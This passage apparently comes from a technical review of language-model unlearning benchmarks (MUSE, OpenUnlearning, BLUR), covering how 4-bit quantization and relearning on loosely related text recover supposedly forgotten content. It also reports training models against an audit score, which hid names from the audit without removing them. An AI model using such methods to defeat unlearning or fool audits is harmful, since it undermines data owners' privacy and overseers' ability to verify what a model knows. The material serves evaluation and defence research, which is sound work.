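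The KL penalty preserved more utility than retain training, but it left privacy leakage close to the target model's −99.8, while retain training pushed it past +100. Even without a recovery test, the results for NPO with retain training show shallow forgetting. The model had stopped reciting the articles, with a verbatim score of 1.2, but it scored 54.6 on questions about them, much closer to the target model than to the retrained one. The adapted Who's Harry Potter method had the same weakness on the books, where verbatim memorization fell from 99.8 to 18.0 but knowledge fell only from 59.4 to 55.7. Lynch and colleagues had found a similar gap in the original Harry Potter model.

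In the MUSE paper's experiments, task vectors removed almost nothing from either corpus. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which lists them among the methods that are especially effective against memorization.

On the books, NPO with the KL penalty came closest to the retrained model. It scored 17.0 on verbatim memorization and 25.0 on knowledge, while the retrained model scored 14.3 and 28.9. Its utility fell from 66.9 to 44.6. To test the last two criteria, Shi and colleagues enlarged the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens and, separately, split it into four requests processed in turn. The utility of the gradient ascent and NPO methods tended to fall as the forget set grew and as the requests accumulated.

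MUSE did not include a relearning attack or a quantization test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that data owners may also want assurance that nobody can extract their information by probing a model's intermediate activations, and that the benchmark doesn't check this. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the more basic objection that methods unlearn a large collection of sentences while the evaluation covers only a very small part of it.

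### Rounding to 4 bits

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the six gradient ascent and NPO methods on MUSE's target models, then rounded the weights to 8 and then 4 bits. They skipped 2 bits because rounding that coarsely damages any model too much. Operators often serve quantized models, so this tests ordinary use as much as an attack. The table gives the results for the books, with the full-precision score first and the 4-bit score second.

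| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
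| NPO + retain training | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

Rounding the weights raised the verbatim scores on the novels from almost zero to between 66 and 76 for three of the four methods that protect utility. Rounding adds no text and involves no training on the novels, so it can't have taught the models these passages. It slightly lowered the verbatim score of the retrained model, which serves as a control. The novels must therefore still have been in the unlearned weights, a firmer conclusion than most relearning attacks allow.

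Plain gradient ascent survived the test only because the model was already useless.

Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned using methods with utility protection retained 21% at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit rounding, of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Both figures come from adding the two memorization scores for the four methods on both corpora and dividing by the target model's total at the same precision. Rounding also lowers the target model's scores, so the second figure is only about 62% when measured against the full-precision target.

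The word "retained" also overstates what this ratio measures. By the same calculation, the retrained model, which never saw the forget set, "retains" 34% at full precision and 44% at 4 bits. The unlearned models therefore scored below the retrained model at full precision and far above it at 4 bits. Rounding the weights does recover unlearned knowledge, but the 83% should be compared with the retrained model's 44%.

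With 8-bit rounding, the unlearned models behaved much as they did at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, brought back about as much unlearned content on the news corpus as simple 4-bit rounding did. Rounding could also change the sign of the privacy leakage score. On the news corpus, the score for NPO with retain training went from 107.2, which indicates severe over-unlearning, to −99.8, the same as the target model's. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) later used rounding to test the reliability of such metrics.

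The effect also appeared on RWKU, where 4-bit rounding raised a refusal-trained model's adversarial score from 34.2 to 66.9, but raised NPO's score on plain questions only from 36.1 to 42.7. RMU had withstood 4-bit rounding on WMDP, but on the Harry Potter books rounding raised its verbatim score from 14.2 to 50.5 and its utility from zero to 41.8. The two experiments used different models and settings, so RMU's resistance on WMDP doesn't show that the method is robust in general.

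### Why small changes disappear

Quantization divides the weights into blocks and allows only evenly spaced values in each. With N bits, the spacing is

step = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

In a block whose largest weight is 0.8, the rounding step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits. The table uses the weight from the earlier example, which unlearning moved from 0.412 to 0.405, and adds 8-bit rounding.

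| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.412 | 0.405 |
| 8 bits | 0.4125 | 0.40625 |
| 4 bits | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The change survives rounding to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits erases it except in weights that happen to lie close to a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a shift of 0.007 moves about 7% of them across a boundary at 4 bits and all of them at 8 bits.

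Unlearning methods deliberately make only small changes to the weights. MUSE uses a learning rate of 0.00001, one-thirtieth of the peak rate used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the retain-set terms also keep the model near its starting point. Zhang and colleagues argue that the quantized unlearned model therefore ends up almost identical to the quantized target model. Their results fit this account well. On the books, all four utility-protecting methods have 4-bit knowledge and utility scores within about five points of the 4-bit target's. The account also explains why utility often rose after rounding, since rounding undid the damage from unlearning along with the forgetting.

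Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, add a second explanation. They plotted the losses of an unlearned news model while moving its weights in random directions, and the forget loss changed much more steeply than the retain loss. The model forgets only within a narrow region of possible weights, so a small change to the weights can undo the forgetting while the model's other knowledge survives. This is compatible with the first explanation, which concerns how far unlearning moves the weights.

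Wang and colleagues report that unlearned news models retained about 13% of the target's knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. These percentages match the unlearned models' verbatim scores alone, divided by the full-precision target's verbatim score. The result isn't an independent replication, because the scores for the unmodified methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues.

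### Larger steps in fewer places

If small changes disappear, the obvious remedy is to make larger ones. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001. Doing this across the whole network badly damages the model, so their method, SURE, first measures how strongly each module (an attention head, for example) affects the forget loss:

s_i = ‖gradient of the forget loss with respect to the weights of module i‖

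It then updates the highest-scoring modules, between 1% and 10% of all modules in the books experiments, and freezes the rest. The table compares 4-bit models on the books with and without SURE. The 4-bit retrained model scores 13.6, 24.1 and 62.0 on the same measures.

| Method | Verbatim | Knowledge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 17.9 → 0.0 | 33.7 → 4.8 | 51.9 → 46.2 |
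| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.6 → 16.4 | 34.6 → 28.4 | 51.3 → 35.5 |
| NPO + retain training | 66.0 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 24.4 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
| NPO + KL | 70.9 → 16.1 | 34.2 → 36.9 | 50.4 → 34.9 |

SURE stopped the models from reciting the novels after rounding. It was less effective at removing knowledge of the novels, which rose slightly for NPO with the KL penalty, and it lowered utility by 6 to 16 points. Even before rounding, SURE reduced the score of gradient ascent with retain training on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe SURE as highly sensitive to its settings and offer it as a first attempt.

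For three of the four methods, the full-precision baseline scores in the SURE comparison differ from those in the main experiment, while the 4-bit scores are the same. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty, for instance, has a full-precision verbatim score of 13.0 in one and 23.8 in the other. The 4-bit score of 75.6 is a large recovery from either starting point, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

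Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of utility by rounding the most sensitive weights during unlearning, to mimic the rounding applied later. They also updated only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news corpus at 4 bits, gradient ascent with the KL penalty reached a utility of 38.9 with their method, compared with 32.5 with SURE. Verbatim memorization was slightly higher than with SURE, and knowledge memorization was slightly lower. The 4-bit retrained model has a utility of 46.5.

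Another proposal, in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026), is to concentrate the unlearning in LoRA's small set of added weights so that the change is large enough to survive rounding. But using added weights does not guarantee that unlearning will survive. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods that used added weights on a newer Llama 3 model, with data from TOFU, MUSE's news corpus and a set of biographies. Again, 8-bit rounding was harmless, but 4-bit rounding brought forgotten content back. No method combined strong forgetting, high utility and resistance to rounding, and tuning for resistance made accuracy on the retained data collapse.

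## OpenUnlearning: one code base and a test of the metrics

TOFU, WMDP and MUSE each came with separate code, metrics and baselines, so researchers often didn't know how a method tested on one would do on the others. Dorna and colleagues, who include three of TOFU's makers, note that RMU existed only for WMDP, NPO had different formulations on TOFU and MUSE, and the newer method UNDIAL ran on none of the three. TOFU also had no version of MUSE's membership inference test. Anyone who wanted a full comparison had to rewrite each method for each benchmark, and differences in implementation could be mistaken for differences between methods.

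OpenUnlearning, released in March 2025, runs all three benchmarks from one code base. A researcher writes a method once, usually as a new loss function, and can then test it on any of them. The preprint describes 9 unlearning methods. The project's public repository, locuslab's *open-unlearning* (2024), listed 11 in June 2025, and the version of the paper that Dorna and colleagues published at NeurIPS has 13. Both versions of the paper report 16 evaluations and more than 450 released models. The suite also includes three recovery tests: relearning, quantization and probing.

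Dorna and colleagues modified TOFU for OpenUnlearning. In their experiments, they tested models on paraphrased questions instead of the training questions. They also used GPT-4 to generate more fictitious authors as a holdout set for membership inference tests, and they added starting models from the Llama 3 family with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A run on the smallest takes about 15 minutes, which makes experiments on hundreds of models practical.

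### Sixty models with a known history

Critics had found fault with most existing forgetting scores, and researchers had not agreed on which to trust. Dorna and colleagues therefore tested 12 of the metrics, using TOFU's 10% forget set and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They wanted a metric to be faithful, meaning that it detects knowledge where it exists, and robust, meaning that its result still holds after an attempt to recover the forgotten knowledge.

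To measure the metrics' faithfulness, OpenUnlearning trains 30 models on the facts in the forget set and 30 without them. The fact-trained models see the facts as the original questions and answers, as paraphrased answers, or as Wikipedia-style biographies. The others are trained on the retain set alone, or on the retain set plus either wrong answers to the forget-set questions or biographies of celebrities. Each of these six mixtures is used with five learning rates and two stopping points. The mixtures vary so that a metric can't succeed by reacting to the format of the training data.

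Faithfulness is an AUC, the chance that a model from the first group scores higher than a model from the second. ROUGE has an AUC of 0.79, so it ranks about 711 of the 900 possible pairs correctly.

None of the 30 knowledgeable models had been through unlearning, so the test measures how well a metric detects knowledge that a model uses normally. A metric could score perfectly on faithfulness and still miss knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden, which is why the robustness tests matter.

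### The two robustness formulas

For robustness, Dorna and colleagues used roughly 400 models unlearned with eight methods. Their relearning attack fine-tunes a model on the whole 10% forget set for one epoch. This teaches the answers again, so they give the retrained model the same training and compare the gains:

R = min(gain of the retrained model / gain of the unlearned model, 1)

Suppose the attack raises the retrained model's ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.52 and an unlearned model's from 0.38 to 0.68. The gains are 0.12 and 0.30, so R is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4. The unlearned model gained two and a half times as much as the retrained model, which was seeing the answers for the first time, so it had probably kept some of them, and its earlier score of 0.38 was misleading. If it had gained only 0.10, the ratio would be 1.2, which the cap would reduce to 1.

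Quantization adds no information, so the score shouldn't rise at all:

Q = min(score before rounding / score after rounding, 1)

A metric that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 after 4-bit rounding scores 0.5. The preprint appears to invert this ratio, which would give the same metric a perfect 1. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, restate the ratio as given here.

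Dorna and colleagues leave out models that lost more than 20% of their utility, since nobody would deploy them. They also leave out any model whose score on the metric being tested still indicates knowledge of the forget set, using a cutoff from the 60 models. They therefore test each metric on a somewhat different set of unlearned models. For the quantization test, they keep only models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, 0.00001, where rounding does the most damage.

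They combine the results with harmonic means, first of Q and R and then of that figure and faithfulness. ROUGE scored 0.93 on quantization and 0.48 on relearning:

robustness = 2 × 0.93 × 0.48 / (0.93 + 0.48) = 0.63

overall = 2 × 0.79 × 0.63 / (0.79 + 0.63) = 0.70

The published robustness figure is 0.64, presumably because of rounding. A metric that always returned the same number would score poorly on this scale because it would be perfectly robust but not at all faithful.

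### Extraction strength comes first

The highest overall score went to extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a model must see before it can finish the rest exactly:

extraction strength = 1 − k / |a|

Here |a| is the length of the answer in tokens, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs to complete the answer. A model that can complete a ten-token answer after seeing three tokens scores 0.7, and one that needs nine scores 0.1. Exact memorization, which came second, is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when it sees all the correct tokens before them.

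| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability, paraphrased | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
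| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The truth ratio was the most faithful metric, but its relearning score was among the lowest. (OpenUnlearning redefines the ratio as the true answer's share of the combined probability of a true and a false answer, so a higher value means more knowledge.) The paraphrased probability barely changed after relearning, but it was also the worst at separating the two groups of models, so some of its stability may be insensitivity. Differences of a few hundredths in faithfulness mean little, because there are only 60 models and many differ only in learning rate or training time.

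Three of the four membership inference scores were highly faithful, but all four were fragile. A metric would get a quantization score of 0.48 if rounding roughly doubled its value. Zhang and colleagues had already found that rounding could reverse MUSE's privacy leakage score, which uses Min-K, and this result shows a similar sensitivity in a much larger set of models. Dorna and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that "no metric is truly faithful or robust".

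For probing, Dorna and colleagues passed the activations from layer 11 of the model's 16 through the output layer of a retrained model, rather than training a classifier on them. The probed models did badly on every metric, and 11 of the 12 metrics got a robustness score of 0.99 or 1. These results couldn't separate good metrics from bad ones, so the team left probing out of the overall scores. The near-perfect robustness scores probably reflect a weak probe and aren't evidence that the models had lost the knowledge.

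The settings of a relearning attack matter for the same reason. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varies the attack on the same forget set and model size, using extraction strength as the score. SGD, a common training algorithm, recovered nothing from any model, and another common algorithm destroyed the utility of all of them. Mixing forget and retain data gave the strongest attack, while most attacks using only one source recovered little. Dorna and colleagues used one fixed attack with forget data alone, so their relearning scores might differ under a stronger one.

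### A rerun with stricter formulas

The original formulas penalise a metric only when its score rises too much. Lee and colleagues object that a score can also fall for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Rounding may make a model write worse, for example, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows. Their versions penalise changes in both directions:

Q = 1 − |score after − score before| / (score after + score before)

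R = 1 − |gain of unlearned − gain of retrained| / (|gain of unlearned| + |gain of retrained|)

In the earlier example, with gains of 0.30 and 0.12, R becomes 1 − 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.57 instead of 0.4. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable, but the ranking of the metrics within each set is informative.

They tested 20 metrics, including the original 12, on 150 models unlearned with the same eight methods. Extraction strength was again the best of the original 12, with an overall score of 0.875, and the next best scored 0.786. ROUGE dropped to 0.46, mainly because it was unstable under relearning. The evidence that membership inference metrics are fragile under quantization was weaker this time, as the four metrics scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on that test, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 originally. The new formula penalizes a large rise less, but it would still give only 0.67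 to a score that doubled, so the choice of models probably made a difference too. Extraction strength looks like a safe choice, while the fragility of membership inference under quantization seems to depend on the setup.

The top score of all, 0.951, went to a metric that Lee and colleagues had designed themselves, the Unlearning Depth Score. It uses activation patching, which copies the activations of one model into another while both process the same text. They start with the target model and replace its activations at one layer with the retrained model's. The correct answer becomes less likely by an amount Δ₁ (measured in log-probability), which shows how much that layer contributes to the forgotten fact. They repeat the replacement with the unlearned model's activations and get Δ₂. The layer's erasure is

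erasure = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The score is the Δ₁-weighted average over layers, excluding those where Δ₁ is negligible. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful to the target model as the retrained model's, and a score of 0 means the target model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations.

For the answer "historical fiction", replacing layer 13's activations with the retrained model's caused a drop of 1.299, while replacing them with those of a model trained to refuse caused a drop of 0.299. Erasure was 0.23 for that layer and 0.21 for the whole answer. A simpler method, which translates each layer's activations into words, gave an erasure score of 0.80. Unlearning had apparently changed how the model represented the fact, so the simpler method could no longer decode it, although the target model's later layers could.

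The score also showed shallow forgetting in the "I don't know" baseline. In one such model, yes-or-no questions averaged 0.62, but names, book titles and other facts all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partially denies a yes-or-no fact but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so training a model to give that answer about a name changes only its output.

They argue that the score is stable enough for developers to skip routine relearning and quantization tests. Their evidence comes from one forget set, one model size, and a contest whose formulas they had revised. The method also requires the target model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the test of faithfulness and robustness to models that process images.

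### Eight methods, two rankings

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on the 10% forget set. These include UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions after lowering the score of the correct token, and AltPO, which trains it to prefer plausible false answers that it generated. Two other methods train the model to say "I don't know". One fine-tunes it on refusals, as in TOFU, and the other uses DPO to make it prefer a refusal to the true answer.

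The ranking uses ten metrics in three groups. Memorization combines the four metrics with the best overall scores in the test above, inverted so that a higher figure means more forgetting. Privacy measures how close the four membership inference scores are to the retrained model's. Utility combines TOFU's utility score with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three group scores, and the last column gives the same mean without privacy.

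| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
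| "I don't know" with DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

SimNPO has the highest overall score, 0.53, just ahead of RMU. NPO scores 0.15, entirely because of privacy, since its forgetting and utility were both good. Leaving privacy out of the score moves gradient difference from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth.

The ranking without privacy is hard to defend, because it rewards methods for forgetting more than a retrained model would. The preprint repeats 0.58 as the retrained model's score in that ranking, but the model's memorization and utility scores give 0.47, which would put it behind six of the eight methods even though it is the ideal outcome. The main ranking is weak because its order depends largely on the privacy group, which consists of the four membership inference metrics, and these had the lowest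 robustness scores in the paper.

Tuning also affected the result. Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 trials to each method, although the settings they list come to 20 for gradient difference and the plain "I don't know" method and 24 for SimNPO. They picked the best trial by memorization and utility alone, because a real developer would have no retrained model to measure privacy against. This is realistic, but it favours settings that forget too much, which then place lower in the final ranking because of their privacy scores.

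When Lee and colleagues included privacy in the choice of settings, NPO scored 0.75 and came second, behind AltPO at 0.78 and just ahead of SimNPO at 0.73. RMU fell to sixth and UNDIAL, with 0.09, to seventh. Lee and colleagues used fewer models and may have scaled some scores differently, so including privacy may not explain the whole difference. But NPO's score of 0.15 is evidently a poor measure of how well the method can do when it is tuned for the same goal on which it is ranked.

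SimNPO's top ranking is also uncertain, since it removed very little when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran it in the same code base. In their slides, Dorna and colleagues call the ranking of methods "highly variable" and say it depends heavily on how the experimenters tune the models.

Neither ranking includes relearning. Dorna and colleagues used it to grade the metrics, but all ten metrics in the ranking measure a model as the unlearning method left it. A method could therefore rank first even if one epoch of fine-tuning restored everything the model was meant to forget. They explain that relearning and quantization tests require the weights and extra computation, so these tests suit a final audit better than everyday scoring. But they had already relearned the models to grade the metrics, so reporting the results by method would have taken little more work.

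The relearning ratio R is ambiguous. A low R counts against the metric, because the metric indicated forgetting that didn't last. But R is low only when unlearned models regain the material faster than a retrained model learns it, which is also the usual sign of shallow forgetting. Dorna and colleagues report that a significant fraction of the unlearned models relearned this quickly. This is evidence that many of these models had forgotten only superficially, although the paper presents it as a weakness of the metrics.

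### Relearning the released models

Because the models are public, outsiders could run the comparison that the ranking omits. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited all 398 released unlearned models and ran a relearning attack on a selection covering all eight methods. The attack trains a model on some of the forgotten authors and tests it on the others, so the model doesn't see the test answers during the attack. They count an answer as revived if its ROUGE score rises from below half of the target model's score to at least half.

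Results varied widely within a single method, depending on the settings. The revival rate was zero for RMU models with a high Unlearning Depth Score and 70% for those with a low one. For gradient difference, the rates were 2.5% and 80%. A ranking that picks one model per method doesn't show this spread, and a claim such as "RMU resists relearning" means little without the settings.

Song and colleagues also look for a warning sign that would remove the need to run the attack. They ask the model about a forgotten author without giving the name, keep the cases where the model doesn't name the author, and translate its intermediate activations into words. If part of the name is among the ten most likely words at any of the chosen layers, they count the name as still accessible. On their scale, the retrained model scores 0 and the target model scores 1.

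The median unlearned model scored 0.69, and 85% of unlearned models scored higher than the retrained model. NPO had the lowest median by far, 0.00, compared with 0.62 for SimNPO. These medians include badly tuned models, so they don't overturn the ranking, but they show that ranking first doesn't guarantee deep forgetting.

Models with higher scores tended to recover in fewer training steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The score correlated more weakly with the amount revived, at 0.35, and at only 0.18 among models with a forget quality above 0.01, which are the ones a developer might release. It barely predicted which facts would return.

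Song and colleagues also trained against the score by adding a penalty for accessible names to the unlearning loss. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the revival rate rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the names harder for the audit to detect without removing them from the models.

The same experiment is a reason not to replace relearning tests with the Unlearning Depth Score. Lee and colleagues suggest treating a model as erased if it scores above 0.77. Models trained against the audit with a moderate penalty scored 0.78 but had a revival rate of 35%, while "I don't know" models trained with DPO scored 0.81 and had a rate of 2%. The score separated very deep from very shallow forgetting well but was much less informative near the cutoff.

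### What later papers take from the suite

Five papers from 2026, chosen from a single search because they use OpenUnlearning, give an idea of what researchers want from it.

| Paper | What it takes from OpenUnlearning |
|---|---|
| *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* | The whole training and evaluation pipeline |
| *Forget What Comes Next* | A TOFU starting model, and the setup for MUSE and WMDP |
| *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* | Code for six unlearning methods |
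| *Distinguishable Deletion* | Seven baseline methods |
| *K-Bench* | Code for the methods that change the weights |

None of these uses requires a recovery test, so a researcher can take the starting models and baselines and skip the relearning code or use a different test. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* starts all six methods from the same fine-tuned model and then attacks the resulting models with adversarial prompts. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses the shared baselines on all three benchmarks, a kind of comparison that the separate code bases had made difficult.

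But shared code doesn't make new results comparable with those in the original papers. Like OpenUnlearning, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) further trains MUSE's target model on questions and answers before unlearning, because the original was trained only on running text. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) follows OpenUnlearning in using WMDP's own retain corpora to protect general ability, whereas Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text with RMU. Either change could alter the scores of an unchanged method.

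*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, criticises the suite and the three benchmarks for testing a single output channel and counting unlearning as successful once that channel stops leaking. This criticism is fair for the method ranking, but it leaves out the relearning and quantization tests in the same code base.

A sample like this can show the variety of uses, but not how common relearning tests are among the suite's users. Five papers are too few to estimate a rate, and a search that favours papers naming the suite may miss those that use it without saying so prominently. Adding papers found by searching for relearning would bias the sample the other way, because that search selects papers that discuss the attack. It would include Song and colleagues, as well as Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, who relearned their BLADE models for one epoch at OpenUnlearning's learning rate.

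## BLUR: relearning from loosely related text

Most of the relearning attacks on TOFU fine-tune a model on answers from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead used benign relearning, in which the relearning text leaves out the tested answers, and still recovered much of the forgotten material. In 2025, a team with the same lead author built BLUR, a benchmark that supplies such text for several existing suites.

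### Relearning without the answers

The attacker in this study has the unlearned model but neither the original model nor the complete forget set. The attacker picks questions that the unlearned model fails, fine-tunes the model on related text that doesn't answer them, and asks the questions again. Hu and colleagues took this text either from a small part of the forget set, as if it had leaked, or from public information about the same subject.

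They used the first source on TOFU. They took a Phi-1.5 model trained on all the invented authors and used gradient ascent to unlearn the ten in the 5% forget set. The relearning text included only one book title by each author, and they tested the model on the others. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the text included *Promise by the Seine* and the missing title was *Le Petit Sultan*. Before relearning, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning it gave the right title, but after 48 steps it gave "Promise by the River Algiers", probably because it had overfitted to the title in the text.

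The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning and less often after longer unlearning. On a model unlearned for 30 steps, it recovered titles for 40% of the authors after 30 relearning steps but only 20% after 60, so measuring only at the end would have missed half of the recovery.

The Harry Potter version had a similar design. Hu and colleagues further trained Llama 2 on the novels and related discussions, then unlearned them with Eldan and Russinovich's method. For relearning, they used text from one novel, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. They then asked ten questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. The success rate again exceeded 70% for lightly unlearned models. On one question, the model's answer changed from "Emily" to the correct name after 400 steps, then to "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600.

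A second Harry Potter experiment used public information for relearning. The researchers made a Llama 2 chat model memorize eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned them, and fine-tuned the model on an essay by GPT-4 containing general facts about the three main characters. They then gave it the first halves of 15 passages, each 80 words long, and scored its continuations with ROUGE. The scores rose well above the unlearned model's, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. One continuation matched the novel word for word, and another reproduced a different part of the excerpt.

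On WMDP, general public information about the subject restored most of the quality of the models' answers.

### Checking that the text gives nothing away

To check whether the relearning text alone could explain the recovery, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models that had never learned the target material. The original Phi-1.5, trained only on the TOFU relearning text, produced none of the missing book titles at any reported step. Llama 2, trained only on the essay about Harry Potter's characters, scored 0.141 on the novel's passages, compared with 0.145 without it. The text alone therefore couldn't have caused the recovery in either experiment.

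The paper reports no such control for the Hermione test, and one would be hard to build. Llama 2 had learned the name in pretraining, so a model not trained on the extra text from the novels could still answer. The TOFU control is weaker than it could be, because the original Phi-1.5 had not been trained on any of the invented authors. A model retrained on the other 190 authors, and so on TOFU's style of question, would have been a closer match to the unlearned model.

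They explain the effect with a small experiment on lists of English first names. Llama 2 memorized lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned them. Training it again on text that stopped at "Anthony" could bring "Mark" back. The longest relearning run restored the pair in 100% of tests when it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. Gradient ascent and similar methods may leave the association between tokens intact, so restoring one token can bring back the next.

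The choice of text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9%, no better than gibberish. English female names, which contain neither target name, restored it in 20%. The shared word was evidently not enough by itself, and the form of the surrounding text may have mattered as well.

### BLUR's combined questions

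Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR because they thought existing benchmarks keep forget and retain material too far apart. It extends TOFU, Who's Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU with questions that combine the two kinds of material, ordinary exam questions with forget-set terms inserted, and graded relearning data.

Following Thaker and colleagues, BLUR includes combined questions, which join a forget question to a retain question. One asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which comes from *His Dark Materials*. A model that has unlearned Harry Potter should still answer the second part. BLUR has 400 of these prompts for TOFU, 200 for Harry Potter, and many more for the other two datasets.

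The table gives each baseline's retain score on the retain question alone, then on the combined question. The score is ROUGE recall, measured in both cases against the original model's answer to the retain question alone.

| Method | TOFU | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.59 → 0.38 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.09 |
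| NPO | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
| NPO + KL | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

Scores fell by 50% to 84% on Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU. On TOFU they fell by 34% to 43%, except for gradient ascent, which had already damaged the model so badly that its score could not fall much further. These drops are relative to scores on BLUR's own retain questions asked one at a time, not to the published scores for the original benchmarks.

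But the table lacks the most important comparison, because Hu and colleagues left the original model's score on combined questions blank. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that score for WMDP, along with results for RMU and for its own method, which moves activations on forget text towards those of nearby retain text.

| Model | Retain question alone | Combined question | Combined score as a share of the original model's |
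|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 | 24% |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.29 | 0.08 | 34% |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 | 24% |
| NPO + KL | 0.20 | 0.03 | 14% |
| SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 | 44% |
| RMU | 0.56 | 0.13 | 54% |
| RA² | 0.57 | 0.17 | 70% |

The original model, before any unlearning, loses 76% of its score when the questions are combined. An example in the BLUR paper suggests why. The model begins its answer with a prime number p when asked only about Euler's theorem, but with a number n and its prime factors when asked about the theorem after a virology question. The two answers share few words, so the ROUGE score drops regardless of what the model knows.

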